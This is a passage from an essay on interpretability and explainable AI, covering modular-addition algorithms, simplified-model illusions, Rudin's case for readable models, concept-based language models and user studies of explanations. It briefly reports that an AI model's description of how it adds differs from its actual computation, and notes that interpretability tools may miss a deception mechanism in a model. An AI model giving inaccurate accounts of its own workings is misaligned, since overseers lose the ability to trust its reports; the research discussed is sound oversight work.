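The method Claude describes gives the right answer for any two numbers, so an outsider who compared it only with Claude's answers would find nothing wrong. Claude's description probably differs from its internal computation because the model learned to explain addition from human texts and learned to perform it separately during training. Anthropic cites the limits of what people can learn by talking to a model as a reason to look inside it. The example concerns a sum that the model does without writing out steps, so it doesn't show that every explanation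 a model gives is wrong.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a different account of addition. It finds that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, like points on a spiral staircase, and proposes that the models add two numbers by combining the numbers' positions on it. Interventions on the models support this proposal. The accounts may be more similar than they seem, because on a helix that turns once every ten numbers, the angle gives the last digit and the height gives the approximate size. Researchers can therefore describe similar computations in different terms. They can also find different computations behind the same answers.

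### The clock and the pizza

Small networks trained on modular addition can learn different algorithms for the same task. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues note in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024) that researchers first thought such networks shared one algorithm and later found several. Zhong and colleagues (2023) named two of these algorithms the clock and the pizza.

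Both algorithms place each number $n$ on a circle at the angle $\theta_n = 2\pi k n / p$, where $p$ is the number at which counting starts again and $k$ is a whole number. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs, using products such as

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two inputs instead. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 o'clock. Sometimes the midpoint lies in the direction opposite the average of the two numbers, but doubling gives the same answer, because opposite hours differ by 6 and doubling makes that difference 12, a full circle.

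The pizza method fails when the two numbers are exactly opposite, such as 9 and 3, because their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. This can't happen if $p$ is odd, but it can come close. The scores that the two algorithms give to a possible answer $c$ are proportional to

$$\text{clock: } \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c), \qquad \text{pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\Big|\,\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c).$$

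When $p = 59$, $k = 1$ and the inputs differ by 29, the extra factor in the pizza's score is only 0.03. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $k$. With $k = 2$, the factor for the same pair is almost 1.

Both algorithms give the correct answer for every pair of numbers, so an observer who sees only the answers can't distinguish them. The scores for all possible answers provide a clue, because the pizza algorithm's scores depend on the difference between the inputs. Which algorithm a network learned depended on details such as its architecture and starting weights, and some networks used both.

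### Simplified copies outside familiar data

A copy built from a network's own internal values can still depend on the data used to build it. Friedman and colleagues tested this on two-layer transformers trained to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. These models use attention to find the bracket that needs closing, by comparing a vector for the current position with vectors for earlier positions. The researchers simplified the vectors by keeping only the few directions that varied most across 1,000 training sequences, a common step in analysing networks.

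With only four directions left, the simplified copy made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket sequences. On new sequences, the original remained almost perfect but the copy often disagreed with it, so a researcher who studied only the copy would have underestimated the network. The copy seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed for new sequences.

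Another simplification had the opposite effect. When Friedman and colleagues made attention select only the highest-scoring earlier position, the copy matched the original on everything except sequences nested more deeply than in training. On those sequences, the copy did slightly better, so a researcher relying on it would have missed some of the network's errors.

They found a similar problem in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified copies matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest effect came from simplifying one attention component that helps repeat names used earlier in a program, which reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no noticeable gap, perhaps because other clues in real code also indicate which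 bracket comes next. The networks were all small, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to large language models. The tests still show why researchers need to compare a copy with its original on the kind of input their conclusion is about.

### When the copy lacks a mechanism

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, calls the general difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. A replacement model may reproduce the original's behaviour with different algorithms, so it can add or omit mechanisms. If researchers find no mechanism for deception in the replacement, they can't conclude that the original has none.

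The training objective for cross-layer transcoders can favour the wrong mechanism. Suppose a network identifies Texas from Dallas at one layer and Austin from Texas at a later one. Because a replacement neuron can write to every later layer, a single neuron that responds to Dallas could supply both outputs directly. This would match the original's MLP outputs with fewer active neurons, which the sparsity penalty rewards. But the graph would then show one step instead of the original network's two.

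Barez and colleagues suggest testing for such differences with interchange interventions. A researcher copies an intermediate value from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts. The small model's two programs, one adding $2a$ and $6ab$ and the other multiplying $a$ by $2 + 6b$, give the same output on every ordinary input, so outside views cannot distinguish them, but an interchange intervention can. On the input $(1, 1)$, the first program stores 6 for its interaction term, and the second stores 8 for its bracket. If we insert these values into runs on $(0.5, -0.5)$, the first program returns $1 + 6 = 7$ and the second returns $0.5 \times 8 = 4$.

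Internal access therefore lets researchers distinguish programs that compute the same function, provided that they intervene on the original model. Studying a replacement brings back several limits of studying a model from the outside. Its fidelity depends on the inputs, its fixed parts can hide interactions, and a close match in outputs doesn't establish a shared mechanism. Interventions can confirm a mechanism that researchers have already proposed, as they did for Texas, but they can't test for one that the replacement never revealed. Barez and colleagues report that the circuits researchers identify typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. The unexplained part could include a mechanism that matters only in rare cases.

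## Whether an outside view gives understanding

An outside view can't establish a model's mechanism, but that may not matter to someone who only needs to know roughly what the model responds to. Researchers disagree about whether such a view counts as understanding, and about whether anyone should settle for it when important decisions are at stake. Rudin thinks they shouldn't. Her case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

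1. An explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.
2. People can't trust an explanation that is wrong somewhere when the stakes are high.
3. For most high-stakes problems, somebody could build a readable model that is just as accurate.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore rest on readable models, not on explained black boxes.

The conclusion depends most on whether readable models are available, because people who could use one would have little reason to accept even a good explanation of a black box. If they couldn't, a flawed explanation might still be better than none.

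### False or merely incomplete

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the black box. This is largely right about surrogates. A single tree can reproduce a random forest's output for every input, but it is usually too large to read. A surrogate small enough to read will normally disagree with a complicated model on some inputs.

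Many explanations are not copies of the model, though. The flat partial dependence curve for $b$ in the small model $f(a,b) = 2a + 6ab$ is a correct average. It doesn't show that $b$ raises the prediction for some records and lowers it for others, but it is consistent with that.

Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, relates such cases to an old distinction between full and partial explanations. A partial explanation names only some of an event's causes. If a doctor says that smoking caused a patient's lung cancer, the explanation isn't false merely because it omits the patient's genes. Mittelstadt counts most methods for explaining AI systems as partial explanations, and considers a surrogate a tool for deriving explanatory statements about the model rather than an explanation itself.

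Rudin suggests calling these results "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because the word "explanation" encourages people to read them as the model's reasons. In her example of a re-arrest model that doesn't use race, it could be true that the model predicts more arrests among black defendants, but it would be false to say that it predicts a particular arrest because the defendant is black. A surrogate that uses race could lead a reader to either conclusion, so the reader needs to know which one the evidence supports.

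A summary can also be useful without showing how the model works. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a diagnosis model that shows similar cases to support its answer. A doctor can judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant without knowing anything about the model's calculations.

### Trusting an explanation that is sometimes wrong

Rudin considers a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. Nobody can be sure of any particular explanation without knowing which 10% of cases the surrogate gets wrong.

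Disagreements about the output are easy to find, however. An analyst explaining why a bank's model refused an application can check whether the surrogate also refuses it, and discard the explanation if it doesn't. It is much harder to discover that the surrogate gave the same answer for a different reason, and even a fidelity of 100% wouldn't rule that out. The 90% figure therefore exaggerates the danger that the outputs differ, and doesn't measure the worse danger that the outputs match but the reasons differ.

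The harm from a wrong explanation also depends on how people use it. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. She thinks either a readable model or an explanation of the network would have exposed the problem. Here the explanation only has to suggest a test, such as covering the word and running the network again, and a wrong suggestion takes only a few minutes of the researchers' time.

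Unlike an engineer, a defendant who receives a reason for a high risk score can't run the model again to check it. If the reason is wrong, he may use his one hearing to dispute the wrong fact. Rudin's second premise is therefore strong when an explanation has to justify a decision to someone who can't test it, but weak when engineers use the explanation as a lead to investigate.

The recipient of an explanation may also have reason to doubt the provider. Leblanc quotes the observation that people who ask for explanations and people who provide them often have opposing interests. A provider can deliberately make a harmful model's explanations look harmless, so a recipient who can't test the model needs more than the provider's assurance that the explanation is faithful.

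### Readable models for tables

The claim that readable models are usually as accurate is an empirical one, and Rudin supports it with several cases. The best known is a list of rules that predicts whether a defendant in Broward County will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
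- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies record } i] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f),$$

where the size is the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. It solved the problem for the Broward County data in under a minute, and it proves that no other list of the permitted kind does better. The resulting list has about the same rates of true and false positives as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person.

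A short rule list is also easier to check. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A judge could check the two or three facts in the rule list at a glance. The judge could also see that the list ignores how serious the current charge is. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, and she suspects that many judges don't know this.

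The COMPAS comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks its documentation shows that the model would be readable if the company published it. For evidence about complexity, she turns to a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. She reports that black boxes and readable models performed equally well on FICO's data. Her team entered a readable additive model instead of a black box and won a prize.

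Rudin also worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The researchers made larger gains by reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them. Their most accurate models used a few meaningful features. This is Rudin's own account of one project, but it describes a benefit that comparisons on fixed datasets can't measure.

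Other results on tabular data mostly support her. In the cardiovascular study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, a readable model was about as accurate as the nine others. In Selbæk and Hammer's experiment, readable sums of curves had an average AUC 0.017 below that of the black boxes. That gap may not matter for a mailing list, but a hospital screening thousands of people might miss some patients because of it.

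Rudin gives a general reason to expect readable models to do well. If the data allow many different models to predict about equally well, that group of models, called the Rashomon set, probably includes some simple ones. This isn't guaranteed, since a large set could consist entirely of complicated models.

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states instead that readable models can't adequately handle many interesting real problems. It also reports an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can read it. That argument applies only where the black box does better, and Rudin writes that in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance she hasn't found a high-stakes problem that needed one. Neither view can be confirmed for a given problem until someone has looked for a readable model. Rudin therefore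 suggests that the law could require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Her stronger proposal would forbid a black box for certain decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists.

Readable models can be hard to explain too. *No silver bullet* points out that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and its subtitle asserts that such models "must be explained". A decision tree with two splits shows why. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a low income or high debt. Its tree tests income first, refuses people with low incomes, and then tests the debt of the rest. An applicant with a high income and high debt follows a branch that reads "high income and high debt: refuse". She might think her high income contributed to the refusal, when her debt alone would have been enough. Although she can read the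 whole tree, she still has to work out which conditions mattered.

### Readable language models

Rudin's advice assumes that a system's builder can choose a readable model. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts her criticism of explanations but thinks large language models have removed this choice in many fields, because "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". For example, a short list of rules cannot summarise a benefit claimant's letter.

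Leonelli proposes using the language model only to read and write, and leaving the decision to a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables in which each has stated probabilities given the variables that point to it. For a benefit claim, experts would specify variables such as employment, income and residency in advance. The language model would extract their values from the claimant's documents, and the network would calculate whether the person is eligible and flag values that conflict. The claimant could then dispute a particular variable or probability. Leonelli argues that with a LIME or SHAP explanation, the claimant could only dispute an approximation of the model.

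This would let people inspect how the decision is made, but not how the language model interprets the documents. If the language model mistook a yearly income for a monthly one, the network might flag the figure as implausible, but it would probably not flag a smaller mistake. Leonelli acknowledges that translating language into variables is the most uncertain part of the design, and offers the framework as a research programme rather than a tested system.

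Researchers can also build readable parts into a neural network. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head, and add up the similarities to choose a class. The comparisons are steps in the network's computation, so they are not a separate account of it. These classifiers were nearly as accurate as the networks they were based on.

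In August 2026, Guide Labs reported something similar for language. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that generates text by filling in blocks of masked tokens. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. During training, the model had to learn these concepts as well as predict text. Just before it chooses a token, its internal state passes through a layer that expresses it as a sum of concepts plus whatever the concepts don't cover.

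In simplified notation, let $c_i$ be the strength of concept $i$, $e_i$ the direction that represents it, $r$ the remainder and $W_y$ the weights for token $y$. The score of token $y$ is then exactly

$$\ell_y = \sum_i c_i\, e_i^\top W_y + r^\top W_y.$$

Each term is the contribution of one concept, and a user can raise or lower a concept's strength to change what the model writes. The training method also helps attribute the output to words in the prompt. Removing a word from an ordinary model's input can produce text unlike anything in its training data, but Steerling-8B was trained on masked text, so masking a word removes the information at that position and still gives the model a kind of input it was trained on.

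The exact sum covers only the last step. A version of the small model with the concepts "$a$" and "$ab$" would give a separate contribution for each, but it wouldn't show how the earlier layers arrived at $ab$. Steerling-8B's earlier layers are an ordinary transformer, so someone who learns that a legal concept raised a word's score may still not know why the network detected that concept. The remainder $r$ can also carry information that no label describes.

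Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary and concept-based models over a thousandfold range of computing power. They found that using concepts reduced performance by a small, fixed amount at every scale, while their four measures of interpretability improved as scale increased. Steerling-8B's average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. If these results hold, they contradict the common assumption that making models readable sacrifices more performance as they grow.

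These results don't yet establish that an equally accurate readable language model exists. For someone choosing between finished models, a shortfall of up to 10% means the two are not equal, however much training each one needed. The developers made all these measurements on their own system, which has 8 billion parameters. That is small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in the largest models. Their interpretability measures are how accurately the model predicts concepts, how well it separates known concepts from unknown ones, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how well the concepts match their labels. A model could improve on all four without people getting any better at predicting what it will write.

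### Explanations as idealised models

Defenders of outside views often reply to Rudin that science constantly uses descriptions that are wrong in some cases. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) compare surrogates and other approximations to Newtonian physics, which works for most engineering but fails at very small scales, and at very large scales when high precision is needed. Engineers can rely on Newtonian physics because they know where it fails.

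In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) argues that explanations such as LIME's compute a different function from the black box and sometimes give different answers, but that these faults don't prevent them from providing significant understanding. Idealised scientific models have both faults and still help people understand. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as if they took up negligible space and didn't attract each other. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 0 °C in 22.4 litres, the law gives a pressure within 1% of the van der Waals equation's, which corrects for both simplifications. In half a litre, the law gives 45 bar and the equation about 35.

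Some distortions are just mistakes, so Fleisher looks for signs that distinguish them from idealisations. A good idealisation makes the model simple enough to grasp, shows which factors make no difference, and highlights the causal pattern the user cares about. The ideal gas law ignores attraction between molecules because attraction hardly matters at ordinary pressures.

In the small model, the same kind of explanation can pass or fail. Close to $a = 0.5$, $b = -0.5$, the linear formula $-a + 3b + 1.5$ leaves out the interaction between changes in the two features. If neither feature moves by more than 0.1, the interaction changes the output by at most 0.06, so the omission is harmless. The global copy $2a$ is even simpler, but it leaves out $b$, which can change the output by as much as 12. By Fleisher's second sign, the copy is a distortion for anyone who wants to know which features matter.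 This fits his limited conclusion that some uses of these methods provide significant understanding.

*SIDEs* (2024), by Sullivan, describes a case where an idealisation failed. In 2021, the Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution that treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. The shortcut saved computation, but it assigned too much of the blame to farms and too little to highways, and the institute later removed it. The ideal gas law is also false but still useful, so the Dutch model's problem can't have been falsehood alone. The problem was plausibly that people used the model to assign responsibility, which the shortcut distorted. An attribution that divides an interaction by a fixed rule carries the same risk when people use the scores to decide which feature is to blame.

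This defence requires a lot of work from the person who provides the explanation. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that users must know which inputs an approximation is reliable for, where it breaks down and where its accuracy is uncertain. They find that researchers generally avoid testing and documenting these limits, and warn that an approximation can mislead people who don't understand its limits. Physicists spent a long time measuring where the gas laws fail, but an analyst who sends a customer five LIME coefficients has usually made no comparable measurements of how the model behaves on inputs close to that customer's.

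Idealisation also suits some purposes better than others. An engineer looking for faults can tolerate an approximation that an applicant refused by a bank shouldn't have to accept. Fleisher himself says that if a bank owes an applicant the reason for a refusal, the reason must be true. If the bank tells her that her income was too low, but the model refused her for another reason, it hasn't given her what it owes.

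### Explanations as statistics

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) defend outside views by treating explanations as statistics of a function rather than models of it. An explanation reduces the function to a short list of numbers, just as a mean reduces a large dataset to a single number, and nobody objects that a mean is an unfaithful copy of the data. By this definition, SHAP scores belong to the same family as the error rate and measures of fairness.

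The charge that explanations must be wrong fails under this definition, because a correctly calculated statistic is a true fact about the function. But Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an *interpretation* only if it makes an intuitive idea precise and the connection between the two is clear. A counterfactual explanation qualifies because it shows what would have to change to get a different decision, though the answer applies to one person and may not work for anyone else. An anchor also qualifies, within the region its rule covers.

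Researchers can't prove that a formula captures an intuitive idea, but Bordt and colleagues describe two ways to argue that it does. One is to show that different attempts to define the idea lead to the same result. In the 1930s, several independent definitions of what a procedure can compute turned out to be equivalent. The other is to list the properties that any good definition should have and prove that only one formula has them all.

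Some critics think that many attribution methods fail to make the idea of importance precise. The methods all claim to show which features are important to a prediction, yet they give very different answers, so they can't all be making the same idea precise. One reply is that "important" can reasonably mean several things, such as a slope or a share of the prediction's difference from the average, but this only helps if the analyst states which meaning applies. The axioms that uniquely determine Shapley values may not settle the matter either, because they constrain how a total is divided among features, and a loan applicant who asks what was important may not want a division.

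Under this defence, the user needs to know what question the explanation answers, what data or baseline the numbers depend on, and which tempting conclusions don't follow from them. For the small model's score of +0.25 for $a$, this note might be enough: "This is $a$'s share of the difference between this output and the average output of 0, with the interaction split equally. It doesn't show whether raising $a$ would raise the output."

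Even good notes may not prevent mistakes. Bordt and colleagues give the example of the p-value, the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Statistics courses teach this precise definition, yet scientists often mistake the p-value for the probability that there is no effect. Bordt and colleagues conclude that many explanation methods are tools for people with training. That is reasonable for a method meant for data scientists, but it does little to help a bank customer who receives a list of scores.

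### What people learn from explanations

Both defences assume that at least some people understand a model better after seeing an explanation. Testing this requires a measure of understanding, but Speith and his co-authors say it is unclear what understanding an AI system means, and they see this as an obstacle for the field. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes functional understanding, a weak kind that a person can have without being able to fully explain either the model or the world. It can come from knowing which features or concepts a reliable model uses and how these tend to be associated with its outputs. The paper adds that scientists want more than this from explanations. Even so, functional understanding should help people predict what a model will do and notice when it goes wrong, and experimenters can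 test both.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its coefficients while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they were no more inclined to follow the model when doing so would have improved their estimates, and seeing the coefficients made people worse at detecting and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suggest that the additional information overloaded participants.

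These models were all readable, so the result is a warning about Rudin's alternative as well as about explained black boxes. It also shows that someone can know a formula well enough to apply it and still not notice that it has produced an absurd price.

Expertise doesn't reliably prevent misunderstanding. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or plots of an additive model to examine a model trained on data with common flaws, such as missing values and duplicated features. They then surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, and many trusted the tools too much, sometimes inventing reasons why a suspicious pattern made sense. The additive model's plots describe that model exactly, so the mistakes in reading them can't be due to poor fidelity.

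Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. They compared five methods, including LIME and anchors, on film reviews and on a table of personal data used to predict income. The participants were students with some background in computer science or statistics. In one test, they studied a model's predictions with or without explanations, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. The new inputs came without explanations, which could have given the answers away. In the other test, participants saw an input and its explanation, then predicted the model's output for a changed version of that input.

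LIME clearly improved people's predictions for the table, and a method that compares inputs with typical examples helped people predict the effect of changing an input. The study found no clear benefit from the other methods, but with only about 30 participants, it could easily have missed a modest one. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped, so a developer can't treat users' approval as evidence that they understand the model.

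Finding an unsuspected fault is harder still. In the husky experiment, the misleading snow was visible once LIME highlighted it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to depend on artificial signals added to the training pictures, then tested whether three kinds of explanation, including attributions, would reveal the dependence to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective at this, particularly when the signal had no visible shape, such as a blurred background. Attributions could also suggest that a model relied on a signal when it didn't. Explanations would be most valuable for finding unsuspected faults, because a user who already suspects a particular fault can test for it directly on altered pictures.

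Mittelstadt and colleagues had recommended interactive explanations, since people normally explain things to each other by asking and answering questions. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested a version of this idea by comparing a dashboard of explanations with a system that let users ask for explanations in conversation. Users of the conversational system understood the AI system better and trusted it more. But both groups relied on the AI too much, following its advice even when it was wrong, and conversations powered by a large language model made this worse. The researchers suspect that the explanations made people believe they understood the system more deeply than they did.
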